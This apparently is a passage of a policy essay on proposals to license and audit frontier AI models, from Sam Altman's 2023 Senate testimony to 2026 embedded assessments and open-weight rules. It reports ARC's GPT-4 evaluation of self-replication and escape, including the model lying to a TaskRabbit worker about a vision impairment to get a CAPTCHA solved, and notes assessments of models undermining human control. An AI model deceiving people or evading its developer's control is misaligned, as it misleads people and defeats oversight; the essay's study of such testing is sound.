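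To license the creation of a model, though, a regulator would have to predict the result of such an experiment. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting how well AI agents would do on standard tests. Some methods predicted a test score directly from a model's compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and estimated the score from that. Such forecasts would help a regulator, but compute is again one of the inputs. And a predicted score on a programming test is weak evidence about whether a particular model will help someone make a pathogen.

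A developer could narrow the gap by testing an unfinished model at intervals during training and stopping if it approached the line. The license would then have to specify when to test and when to stop, and nobody described such conditions at the hearing. A company that had already spent most of its budget on a training run would have a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous result as below the line.

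A model's capability also changes after release. Marcus told Hirono about Auto-GPT, a program that gave language models access to source code and the internet. Outside developers built it within weeks of OpenAI's launch of plugins for ChatGPT. Tests of GPT-4 alone might not have shown what people could do by combining it with Auto-GPT. A capability threshold therefore needs either a wide margin or repeated tests after release.

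Some capabilities are hard to judge even with full access to a company. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. If a law required a license for any model that greatly accelerated AI research, the regulator would face the same uncertainty while a company waited for its decision.

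### More capable than what?

Under OpenAI's relative test, a regulator wouldn't have to list every dangerous ability. A new model would count as a possible danger because it goes beyond what people have experience with, which makes sense if developers can't predict which new abilities will appear. The test would also free older technology from the rules as evidence of its safety accumulated. To apply it, though, a regulator would have to determine whether a planned model would be more capable than existing ones, and which existing ones had been shown to be safe.

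For the comparison, the regulator would need a common scale. Nobody had a widely accepted one in 2023, but Ho and colleagues have since built a candidate from 1,324 test scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and about 73 percent if its capability is one unit higher and α is 1. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

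The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scores 2.65, a gap large enough that nobody would dispute which is more capable. But when Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is the progress the frontier makes in four or five months. Each score is also uncertain, which makes small differences harder to judge. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses a rescaled version of the same method, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 152 to 158. If a developer released ten models in succession, each 0.1 units better than the last, it could argue every time that it had not clearly gone beyond what was already safe, even though the ten steps together would cover nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

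A single scale can also hide the abilities that matter most. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and they found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. A new model might be average overall but unusually good at virology. OpenAI's relative test, as worded, would exempt that model, while a capability threshold for biological weapons would cover it.

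OpenAI said even less about how a model would qualify as "shown to be safe". The phrase could mean that the model had passed a government test, that an auditor had approved it, or only that millions of people had used it for a year without a disaster, which is weak evidence about rare events. Even evaluations designed to test safety can become unreliable as models improve. In 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he agreed with the safety level at which Anthropic had released that model, but that the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the model's successor.

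Safety also depends on safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse many harmful requests, monitored its users and could suspend their accounts. If a regulator accepted GPT-4 as safe because of these protections, another company might then build an equally capable model without them. Under a literal reading of the relative test, that company would not need a license, because its model would be no more capable than GPT-4. A workable test would have to compare safeguards as well as capability.

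OpenAI used a similar test itself. Altman said in his written answers that a safety board gave extra review before release to some models, generally those likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than the models OpenAI had already deployed, often because it had trained them with far more compute. Models with technical features like those of deployed ones did not go to the board. OpenAI could run this test more easily than a regulator could, because it was comparing its own models and knew how it had built them. Compute was one of the main signs it relied on, so in practice the test may often have depended on whether the new training run was much bigger than the last.

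### A measure taken during training

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare models by perplexity, which developers could measure while a model was still in training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower figure means better predictions. To calculate it, the tester records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss.

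Pretraining loss has some of the advantages of both compute and capability. A developer can track it throughout pretraining, before a finished product exists, and it reflects better algorithms even when compute stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, found that the loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A regulator that looked only at compute could have missed much of an acceleration like that if it came from better algorithms.

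Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He expected transformative new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, but he left the first limit for the industry to set. He proposed an industry standard, whereas Altman had asked for government licenses.

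Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ considerably in what they can do.

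Companies also measure loss differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also have to use the same text. OpenAI calculated its published figures on a private sample of its own code, which competitors presumably can't use.

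## Safety tests and independent audits

At the May hearing, Altman told Senator Kennedy that a model should have to pass safety tests before release, and that outside experts should conduct audits to check whether it had passed.

Altman was referring to dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful. According to the U.S. Senate's record, he was responding to Kennedy's hypothesis that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He gave the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and said OpenAI could give Kennedy's office a long list of other tests.

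The independent auditors would say whether a model complied with "stated safety thresholds" and with "percentages of performance on question X or Y". This implies that someone would set the required scores in advance and the auditors would compare the model's results with them.

Altman's written statement for the same hearing was looser. He asked for safety requirements that included "internal and external testing prior to release and publication of evaluation results", but did not say that a model had to do well on the tests. Read literally, this would have allowed a company to publish an alarming result and release the model anyway.

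### Standards instead of a pause

Altman wanted some standards to apply before training, and he preferred them to the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. He asked Senator Hawley what developers would do after the six months, and whether they would then pause for another six. He expected OpenAI to find something at some point that it did not understand and to need to stop, but he said the company had not yet seen a reason to avoid training another model.

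The letter's answer to his question was that laboratories should spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Both sides wanted standards and audits, but they disagreed about whether training should continue while people worked out the standards.

Altman's account of GPT-4 is a reason to care whether a company sets its safety standards before or after it trains a model. When Senator Coons asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release, Altman said that it had to "meet a bar of safety". He added that OpenAI had spent well over six months after GPT-4 finished training looking for harms and "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI therefore set at least some of the standards after it had the model. A company that does this can learn from what it finds, but it can also choose standards that its model will meet.

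A new model cannot be tested before it is trained, so a regulator could test the previous one and require better security or monitoring if that model was close to having a dangerous ability. Altman did not say whether he meant this, and none of the later documents developed the idea.

### What Kennedy received

Kennedy asked Altman at the hearing to send the information, and Altman agreed. Kennedy then asked in written questions for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and a list of the specific tests a model had to pass before release.

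To describe the evaluations, Altman enclosed the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's published report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. He referred Kennedy to page 4 for a list of safety challenges, pages 4 to 20 for details of the evaluations, and pages 21 to 25 for safeguards.

He described the process OpenAI used to test its models, calling it a snapshot of the company's current approach. A new model went through extensive testing, while small changes to an existing model required only some of the tests. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in one category of risk, or performing about equally well across different types of input. At other times, after discussions with experts and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harmful things), it made an overall judgment about whether its understanding of the risks had "converged"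 to a reasonably stable point that it believed was safe enough.

Convergence is a sensible way to decide when to stop testing. If the tenth group of testers reports the same problems as the ninth, an eleventh may not add much. But an outside auditor would find it hard to say whether a model "is or isn't in compliance" with such a standard, because two careful companies could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Altman also didn't name any test that GPT-4 had to pass before release.

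He explained, fairly, that OpenAI and other frontier laboratories were still researching standardized evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and that he expected the technical work to develop alongside public policy. So the set of tests with pass marks that he had offered Kennedy in May probably did not exist at any company.

The numbers OpenAI did have concerned more ordinary harms. Altman reported in a written statement in May that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99 percent of the time, and was 82 percent less likely to respond to them than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A 99 percent refusal rate works well for offensive jokes. If users made a million requests, a 1 percent failure rate would produce 10,000 answers that OpenAI did not want. Society could tolerate that many offensive jokes, but not that many usable sets of instructions for a biological weapon.

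Percentages are also hard to establish for rare failures. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer, and none succeeds. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would have a run that clean only about 5 percent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, provided that the attempts resemble what real users will try. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. For the catastrophic harms that Kennedy asked about, a regulator would do better to test whether the model has the dangerous ability than to count how often it refuses to use it.

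### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

The *GPT-4 System Card* covered twelve safety challenges. Some were everyday problems, such as false statements, biased or hateful content, privacy, and users trusting the model too much. Others were closer to what Altman had described to Kennedy, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and what OpenAI called risky emergent behaviors, such as making long-term plans and acquiring resources.

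More than 50 outside experts took part in the red teaming. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to let someone build a weapon, but that the model could find obscure public information and explain it to people without training. It also reported that GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails and explain some software flaws, but was no better than existing tools at many other parts of a cyberattack. OpenAI reached these conclusions by judgment, without a score or a pass mark. The automated tests with numerical results that OpenAI described to NTIA covered subjects such as erotic content, hate and self-harm.

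The closest thing to Altman's example was an evaluation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studied risks from advanced AI and whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It connected the model to a simple program that let the model run code, reason step by step, and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, given a cloud computing account and a small amount of money, could earn more, set up new copies, and make itself harder to shut down.

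ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks. The model had to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make sensible plans, hide its traces, and hire people online for small jobs. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and told the worker it had a vision impairment.

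In preliminary experiments, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. But OpenAI acknowledged in the System Card that the evaluation had important limits. ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tested tasks, as a determined attacker with a stolen copy could. It also tested earlier versions, which were worse at solving problems than the released one and could not handle texts as long. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

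Those differences could matter a great deal for a task with many steps. Suppose an escape takes five steps. A model that completes each step half the time will complete all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). A better version that completes each step 90 percent of the time will succeed 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A tester who sees only failures with the early version could easily underestimate the later one.

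ARC's conclusion was probably right, since GPT-4 was in public use for about two years without any known escape. But the final version had not been given ARC's test when OpenAI released it. Two months later, Altman gave Kennedy that test as his example of one a model should have to pass.

### What decides whether an audit constrains anyone

Altman told senators in his opening speech on May 16 that before releasing any new system, OpenAI engaged external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", according to Hendrix's transcript. Writing to NTIA four weeks later, OpenAI said only that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable". It left open who should select the auditors, what standards they should apply to a company, and how an audit should handle systems that keep changing.

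A company that chooses its own auditors can choose lenient ones. OpenAI told NTIA that it selected its outside testers, mostly academics and industry professionals, based on their earlier work. It then evaluated their results and made changes "where appropriate". This is a reasonable way to get advice, but it gives the testers little power over OpenAI, which can ignore their findings and hire others next time.

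Financial auditing, which NTIA had used as a comparison, offers a partial solution. American public companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors must hire them. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, Congress created an oversight board in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. A licensing agency could go further and assign an auditor to each developer. Altman's proposal would allow this, since he asked only that the auditors not belong to the agency. But auditors would also face the shortage of experts that Senator Blumenthal feared for an agency.

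An auditor also needs a standard. If a company writes its own safety policy, an auditor can confirm that the company followed it without learning whether the policy is any good. An audit of GPT-4's release in 2023 could have confirmed that OpenAI had carried out red teaming and published a System Card, but not whether GPT-4's risks were acceptable, because nobody had defined an acceptable level of risk. Altman's answer to Kennedy assumed that such thresholds already existed, whereas OpenAI told NTIA that choosing the right expectations was "an open area of exploration".

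An audit covers a particular version of a model with particular safeguards, but the developer may change both within weeks by training the model further, loosening a filter, or connecting the model to the internet. Under the process that Altman described to Kennedy, OpenAI decided which changes were small enough to need fewer tests. If an audit stays valid after every change a company calls small, a series of these changes can produce a system that no outsider has examined. But requiring a new audit for every change would prevent the company from quickly fixing a safety flaw. A workable rule would list in advance the changes that trigger a new audit, such as a large amount of extra training or access to new tools, and give every audit an expiry date.

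### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

In its NTIA filing, OpenAI said that companies could make voluntary commitments without waiting for a law, on subjects including testing before release. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced such commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. They agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and control of physical equipment, and bias. The list also included models' capacity to copy themselves, an example Altman had given in May. For each significant release, the companies would publish a report on their safety evaluations, the model's limitations and its effects on society. They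 could withhold details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

However, the testing promises applied only to models that were more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the existing models. The companies could therefore keep selling their existing models without further tests, and a new model that only equaled GPT-4 would also be exempt. OpenAI had suggested a similar threshold to NTIA, but based it on models already "shown to be safe" rather than on all models already released.

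The commitments set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release, so a company that found a serious danger in testing and published a report could still release the model without breaking this part of its promise. The White House also did not create any body to check the reports. The companies were to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Congress has not passed any.

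### Government review before release

The US government now examines some models itself under a voluntary framework, which it used for OpenAI's Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that the framework could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. Altman called the review productive and said that although it was voluntary, "we of course did it".

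Unlike the 2023 commitments, this lets government officials examine a model without relying on the company's own report. But 30 days is short compared with the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. It may be enough if the officials have a fixed set of tests and the company has already done most of the work. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is enough. They don't know which tests the officials run or what result would make the officials object.

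Later that month, the administration asked for audits as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan for self-regulation, focused on independent audits and internal controls.

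The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed that by December 31 they will hire an external auditor, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee at each company meet to review compliance.

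These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. The order is also awkward, because each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The standards will be internal, so an auditor who relies on them will be checking a company against its own rules.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers have examined early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* gives GPT-5 as an example. Outside groups tested it in areas including long periods of independent work, deception, planning laboratory experiments, and cyberattacks. They used their own methods, so they relied less on OpenAI's idea of what might go wrong.

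But most such testing has worked like ARC's, with evaluators sending requests to a model from outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern models internally. A company may give an unreleased model access to its own code and computers for months, and a test just before public release would come too late to catch a problem there. GovAI recommends that evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

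Altman promised something like this on September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

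The assessors can see much more than ARC could. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they may receive source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. They can also talk to the researchers who built the systems. METR will choose its own priorities within the training run it examines.

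OpenAI still has a lot of influence over who does the work. It chose the four organizations, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team after checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

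Apollo Research has a better standard to audit against than OpenAI had in 2023. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Evidence can disprove claims like these, so they give the auditor a firmer basis for judgment than a general impression of safety. But even if the claims are true, the model could still be dangerous in ways they do not cover, such as helping a user make a weapon.

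Most current assessments examine a system at one point in time, even though systems change. METR will begin with one training run, and Transluce has six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Several companies had already tried a version of this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was coming. That approach would deal with small changes better than an audit of each new product.

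### Who may publish

In 2023, Altman asked for companies to publish their evaluation results, and the embedded assessors will publish their own reports. OpenAI does not control the assessors' conclusions, but it can influence how much evidence readers see and when.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to delay publication or remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its findings.

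Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions. Transluce may say publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Readers will therefore learn the least about the newest systems, which probably matter most for the risks GovAI describes.

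Altman promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say that the program falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the program, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible. Both judgments seem right, since the pilots are weaker than what Altman promised but much stronger than the outside testing of GPT-4.

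The table below sets the current arrangements beside the requests of May and June 2023 and the commitments that followed in July.

| Element | Requests, May and June 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Government review, 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, for models beyond the 2023 frontier | Yes, for some advanced models | Focus on training and internal use |
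| Pass mark | Yes, but only in speech | No | Not public | No; Apollo Research tests specific claims |
| People from outside the company | Yes | Yes, as red teamers | Government officials | Four organizations |
| Who selects them | Left open | The company | The government | OpenAI |
| Published results | Yes | Yes, with some details withheld | No plan to publish the framework | Yes, with possible redactions and delays |
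| Release blocked after failure | Yes, in Altman's answer to Kennedy | No | No legal power under a voluntary review | Assessors have no such power |

The outside scrutiny that Altman described in 2023 now exists in several forms, but a developer can still release a model after a bad report from an assessor or an objection from a government reviewer. Under his proposal to Kennedy, a company could not have sold a model that failed its tests, and an agency could have revoked its license if it did.

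The closest thing to a veto belongs to a body within OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release over safety concerns. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. A serious finding could therefore stop a model, but only if the committee chose to act on it. Before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

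## What was left out: today's models, small companies and open source

Altman wanted licenses for future models much more capable than anything on sale in 2023. He was clearest about this at the May hearing, when Senator Hirono told him she could not imagine a licensing scheme that could cover the vast range of AI's uses. She mentioned a viral fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images, and Hirono replied that this would not take "an entire licensing scheme". Altman agreed and said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long time.

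Altman's answer to Senator Hirono is the better guide to what he meant, because it was his own explanation and it matches what OpenAI wrote in the following weeks. His "yes" to Senator Graham suggests that licenses would cover current models too, since Graham had asked about licensing "these tools you're creating", but Altman was quickly agreeing with Graham's wording.

### The scope of the exemptions

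Altman and OpenAI described the exemptions several times, each time a little differently.

| Statement | Who would be spared | From what | What would still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Hirono, May 16 | Developers of existing models | Licensing | Labels on generated images |
| Answer to Ossoff, May 16 | Startups, researchers and open-source developers with less capable models | Intensive licensing | "A different framework", possibly with some rules |
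| Blog post, May 22 | Companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" | Licenses, audits and similar mechanisms | "Society's likely approaches", not defined |
| Written answers, June 22 | Smaller firms | "Unnecessary regulation" | Existing law, with the rest an open question |

In the blog post, OpenAI called licenses and audits "burdensome" for developers below the threshold. It thought the risks of existing systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and warned that applying similar standards to them would draw attention away from far more powerful ones. This argument is reasonable if a regulator has few experts, as Senator Blumenthal feared, because reviewing harmless chatbots would leave them less time for dangerous models.

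Altman repeated the point elsewhere. The newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* reported on May 21, 2023, that he had tweeted that regulation should take effect above a capability threshold. In remarks published by Fast Company Middle East, he said that small startups and open-source models below "a certain very high capability threshold" should not face a lot of regulation. He called the charge that OpenAI was attempting regulatory capture "intellectually dishonest". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says possible to get regulation wrong* reported that he said in Taipei, before Britain's AI safety summit that November, that OpenAI had called for regulation "but only of the most powerful systems".

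These statements leave a large gap between the models they exempt and the models they clearly cover. The blog post was about superintelligence, so its "significant" threshold could lie several generations above GPT-4, in which case OpenAI could have released several more models without a license. OpenAI's relative test from June might have covered the next generation, so the company might have needed a license for GPT-5. OpenAI never said whether it had one threshold in mind or two.

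### Capability, not size or method of release

The exemption depended on what a model could do, regardless of who made it or how they released it. In the blog post, the words "below a significant capability threshold" apply to both companies and open-source projects. A three-person startup would have needed a license for a model above the threshold, and so would volunteers who planned to give theirs away. A large company would not have needed one for a model below it.

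Altman told Senator Ossoff that "models that are less capable" could proceed under a different framework. The distinction depended on a model's capability rather than on who developed it, although in his spoken answers he kept naming startups, researchers and the open-source community as the people he wanted to protect. He seems to have assumed that small developers would have less capable models, since few of them could pay for a frontier training run. That was true in 2023, but it becomes less reliable as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

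The June answers come closer to an exemption based on size. Altman listed among the open questions how to ensure that "smaller firms are not unduly burdened with unnecessary regulation". He might have meant only that the threshold should be high enough to exclude most small firms. He might also have meant that a small firm above the threshold should get help, such as longer deadlines or free testing. He probably didn't mean that such a firm could skip the license, because OpenAI would hardly consider a license for a dangerous model "unnecessary".

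Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A company can tell more easily whether it is large than whether a model it has not yet trained will be dangerous. But a rule based on size could miss a small developer with a very capable model. The harms that worried Altman most, such as help with a biological weapon, would be just as serious if the model came from a small company.

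### Were OpenAI's own products left unregulated?

Critics soon noticed that the exemption covered everything OpenAI was then selling. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson quoted the passage on burdensome licenses and audits as proof of an anti-regulatory agenda. She accused Altman of misdirecting the public, first with AGI, which she called an impossible scenario, and then with superintelligence, which she said "we're already solving". Meanwhile, she wrote, he was asking governments to help him and his backers keep their hold on the market for language AI.

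The criticism is correct about licensing. The licenses OpenAI asked for would not have covered GPT-4, as described in the answer to Hirono, the blog post and both June documents. The one exception is a threshold for persuasive models that Altman suggested to Ossoff. GPT-4 arguably met it, but he offered it as an improvised example.

Altman took a stricter position on audits at the hearing than OpenAI did six days later. Blumenthal had asked about the false answers that ChatGPT and Google's Bard give, and whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards of a model's accuracy, like the nutrition labels on food. Altman called this a great idea and said that independent audits were "very important". He was talking about products already in use. OpenAI later counted audits among the burdens that developers below the threshold should not have to bear. It may have meant a more demanding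 kind of audit, but it did not say so.

OpenAI did accept some rules for GPT-4. Altman wrote in June that a wide range of laws already applied to AI, "including to our products". When Graham asked whether OpenAI claimed protection under Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, Altman said it did not. He also supported some new rules for existing systems. He told Senator Hawley that people should know when they are talking to an AI, and that companies should follow disclosure rules if their models could manipulate voters. He told Ossoff that a national privacy law would be good, and that users should be able to keep their data out of training.

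OpenAI gave up nothing by conceding that existing law applied, because it would have applied anyway. Altman could not tell Graham whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue. Labels and privacy rights would have placed new duties on the company, but much lighter ones than a revocable license.

OpenAI had taken a similar view of its products in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European Union officials in 2022, while they were working on the AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even though people could put it to high-risk uses. IBM took a similar position at the Senate hearing. OpenAI's lobbying is consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, because he asked for a license only for models far beyond GPT-3, but it shows that the company resisted a stricter category for its existing technology when legislators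 were drafting one.

### Three developers under the 2023 rules

Suppose a startup sells a tutoring program that uses GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets outside software send requests to a model. The startup would not need a license because it has not trained a model, and OpenAI would not have needed one for GPT-4 either. If OpenAI later moved its customers to a model above the licensing threshold, OpenAI would hold the license, but the startup's product would stop working if the agency revoked it. The startup would also have some legal responsibility of its own, since Altman wanted companies that build on AI services to be accountable for the choices they control.

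The documents do not explain when building on a model counts as making a new one. The startup might train OpenAI's model further on its own data, or give it new tools, as the makers of Auto-GPT did. Nobody said whether the startup or OpenAI would have to test the combined product.

A university laboratory training a small language model, for example, would need no license or audit. It would not have to register the training run, because OpenAI suggested registration only for training expected to produce highly capable models. The laboratory would still have to follow existing law and whatever rules the "different framework" contained. Altman told Welch that smaller developers must still "comply with things", but he never specified what they were.

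The answer changes if the laboratory trains its small model on data about viruses. Altman suggested to Ossoff that any model able to help create novel biological agents should need a license, so the laboratory might need one under his spoken proposal. It might not need one under OpenAI's written proposal from June, which covered only the most capable foundation models, because a model that works only with biological data may not be a foundation model. The laboratory also might not know what the model can do until somebody tests it, and none of the documents say whether developers who believe they are below the licensing threshold must check.

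The third developer is a company that matches the frontier and plans to publish its model's weights (the trained parameters). It would need a license under a fixed threshold set below the frontier. But under OpenAI's relative test, it might not need one if a rival had already shown an equally capable model to be safe, even if that model was safe only because the rival controlled access to it.

### What happens to license conditions once anyone can download a model

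An open-weight developer could meet some of the license conditions OpenAI had suggested by assessing a model's risks before release and protecting the model during training. But a large part of security at a frontier company is preventing theft of the weights, which serves no purpose once a developer has published them online.

Monitoring a downloaded model is harder still, because it runs on the user's own machine, where its developer cannot see what people ask, close an account or correct a fault that appears later. Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that OpenAI could detect a user who generated false election posts in large numbers, even if a single such post would be acceptable. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI kept business customers' API data for 30 days to enforce its rules. Both methods work because every request passes through OpenAI's computers.

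NTIA asked for views on models with publicly available weights. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted hackers working for foreign states who used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. The company added that a malicious user who has the weights can often remove a model's safeguards. It therefore recommended that developers test an open model after changing it in the ways an attacker could, including by training it further.

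A license could still allow open release on special terms, such as letting a company train a model but making it wait before publishing the weights. Altman seemed to expect such a delay even without a rule. According to The Decoder, he said in Munich in May 2023 that open-source developers would not lag far behind, and that very good open models would arrive "a few years later, when we know what the limits are".

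A delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving the detection of new diseases, and giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models so they could strengthen their defenses. It also acknowledged that society would lose something by waiting, because researchers use public weights to study how models work, and other users run open models on their own devices or adapt them to their needs.

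An American license requirement would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights. The 2023 documents do not say whether an American company would need permission to use or modify a foreign model above the licensing threshold. By July 2026, officials in Washington were considering curbs on Chinese open-source AI, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

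### OpenAI's later positions on open models

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI kept the principle that the method of release should not decide who is covered, but replaced the capability threshold with one based on cost. It wrote that developers of highly capable models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risks and reduce any high risk before release. This would apply to both open weights and APIs. OpenAI wrote that developers of much cheaper models should not have to do so.

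Part of the reason was the price of the assessment. A $1 million assessment, for example, would add half a percent to the cost of a $200 million model but 50 percent to the cost of a $2 million one. OpenAI also thought, based on the evidence it had, that cheap models were much less likely to be dangerous. It did not say where between those two costs the duty to assess a model should begin.

The comment is much milder than the 2023 proposals. OpenAI did not ask for licenses, registration or independent audits, and would have developers assess their own models. It strongly supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing AI.

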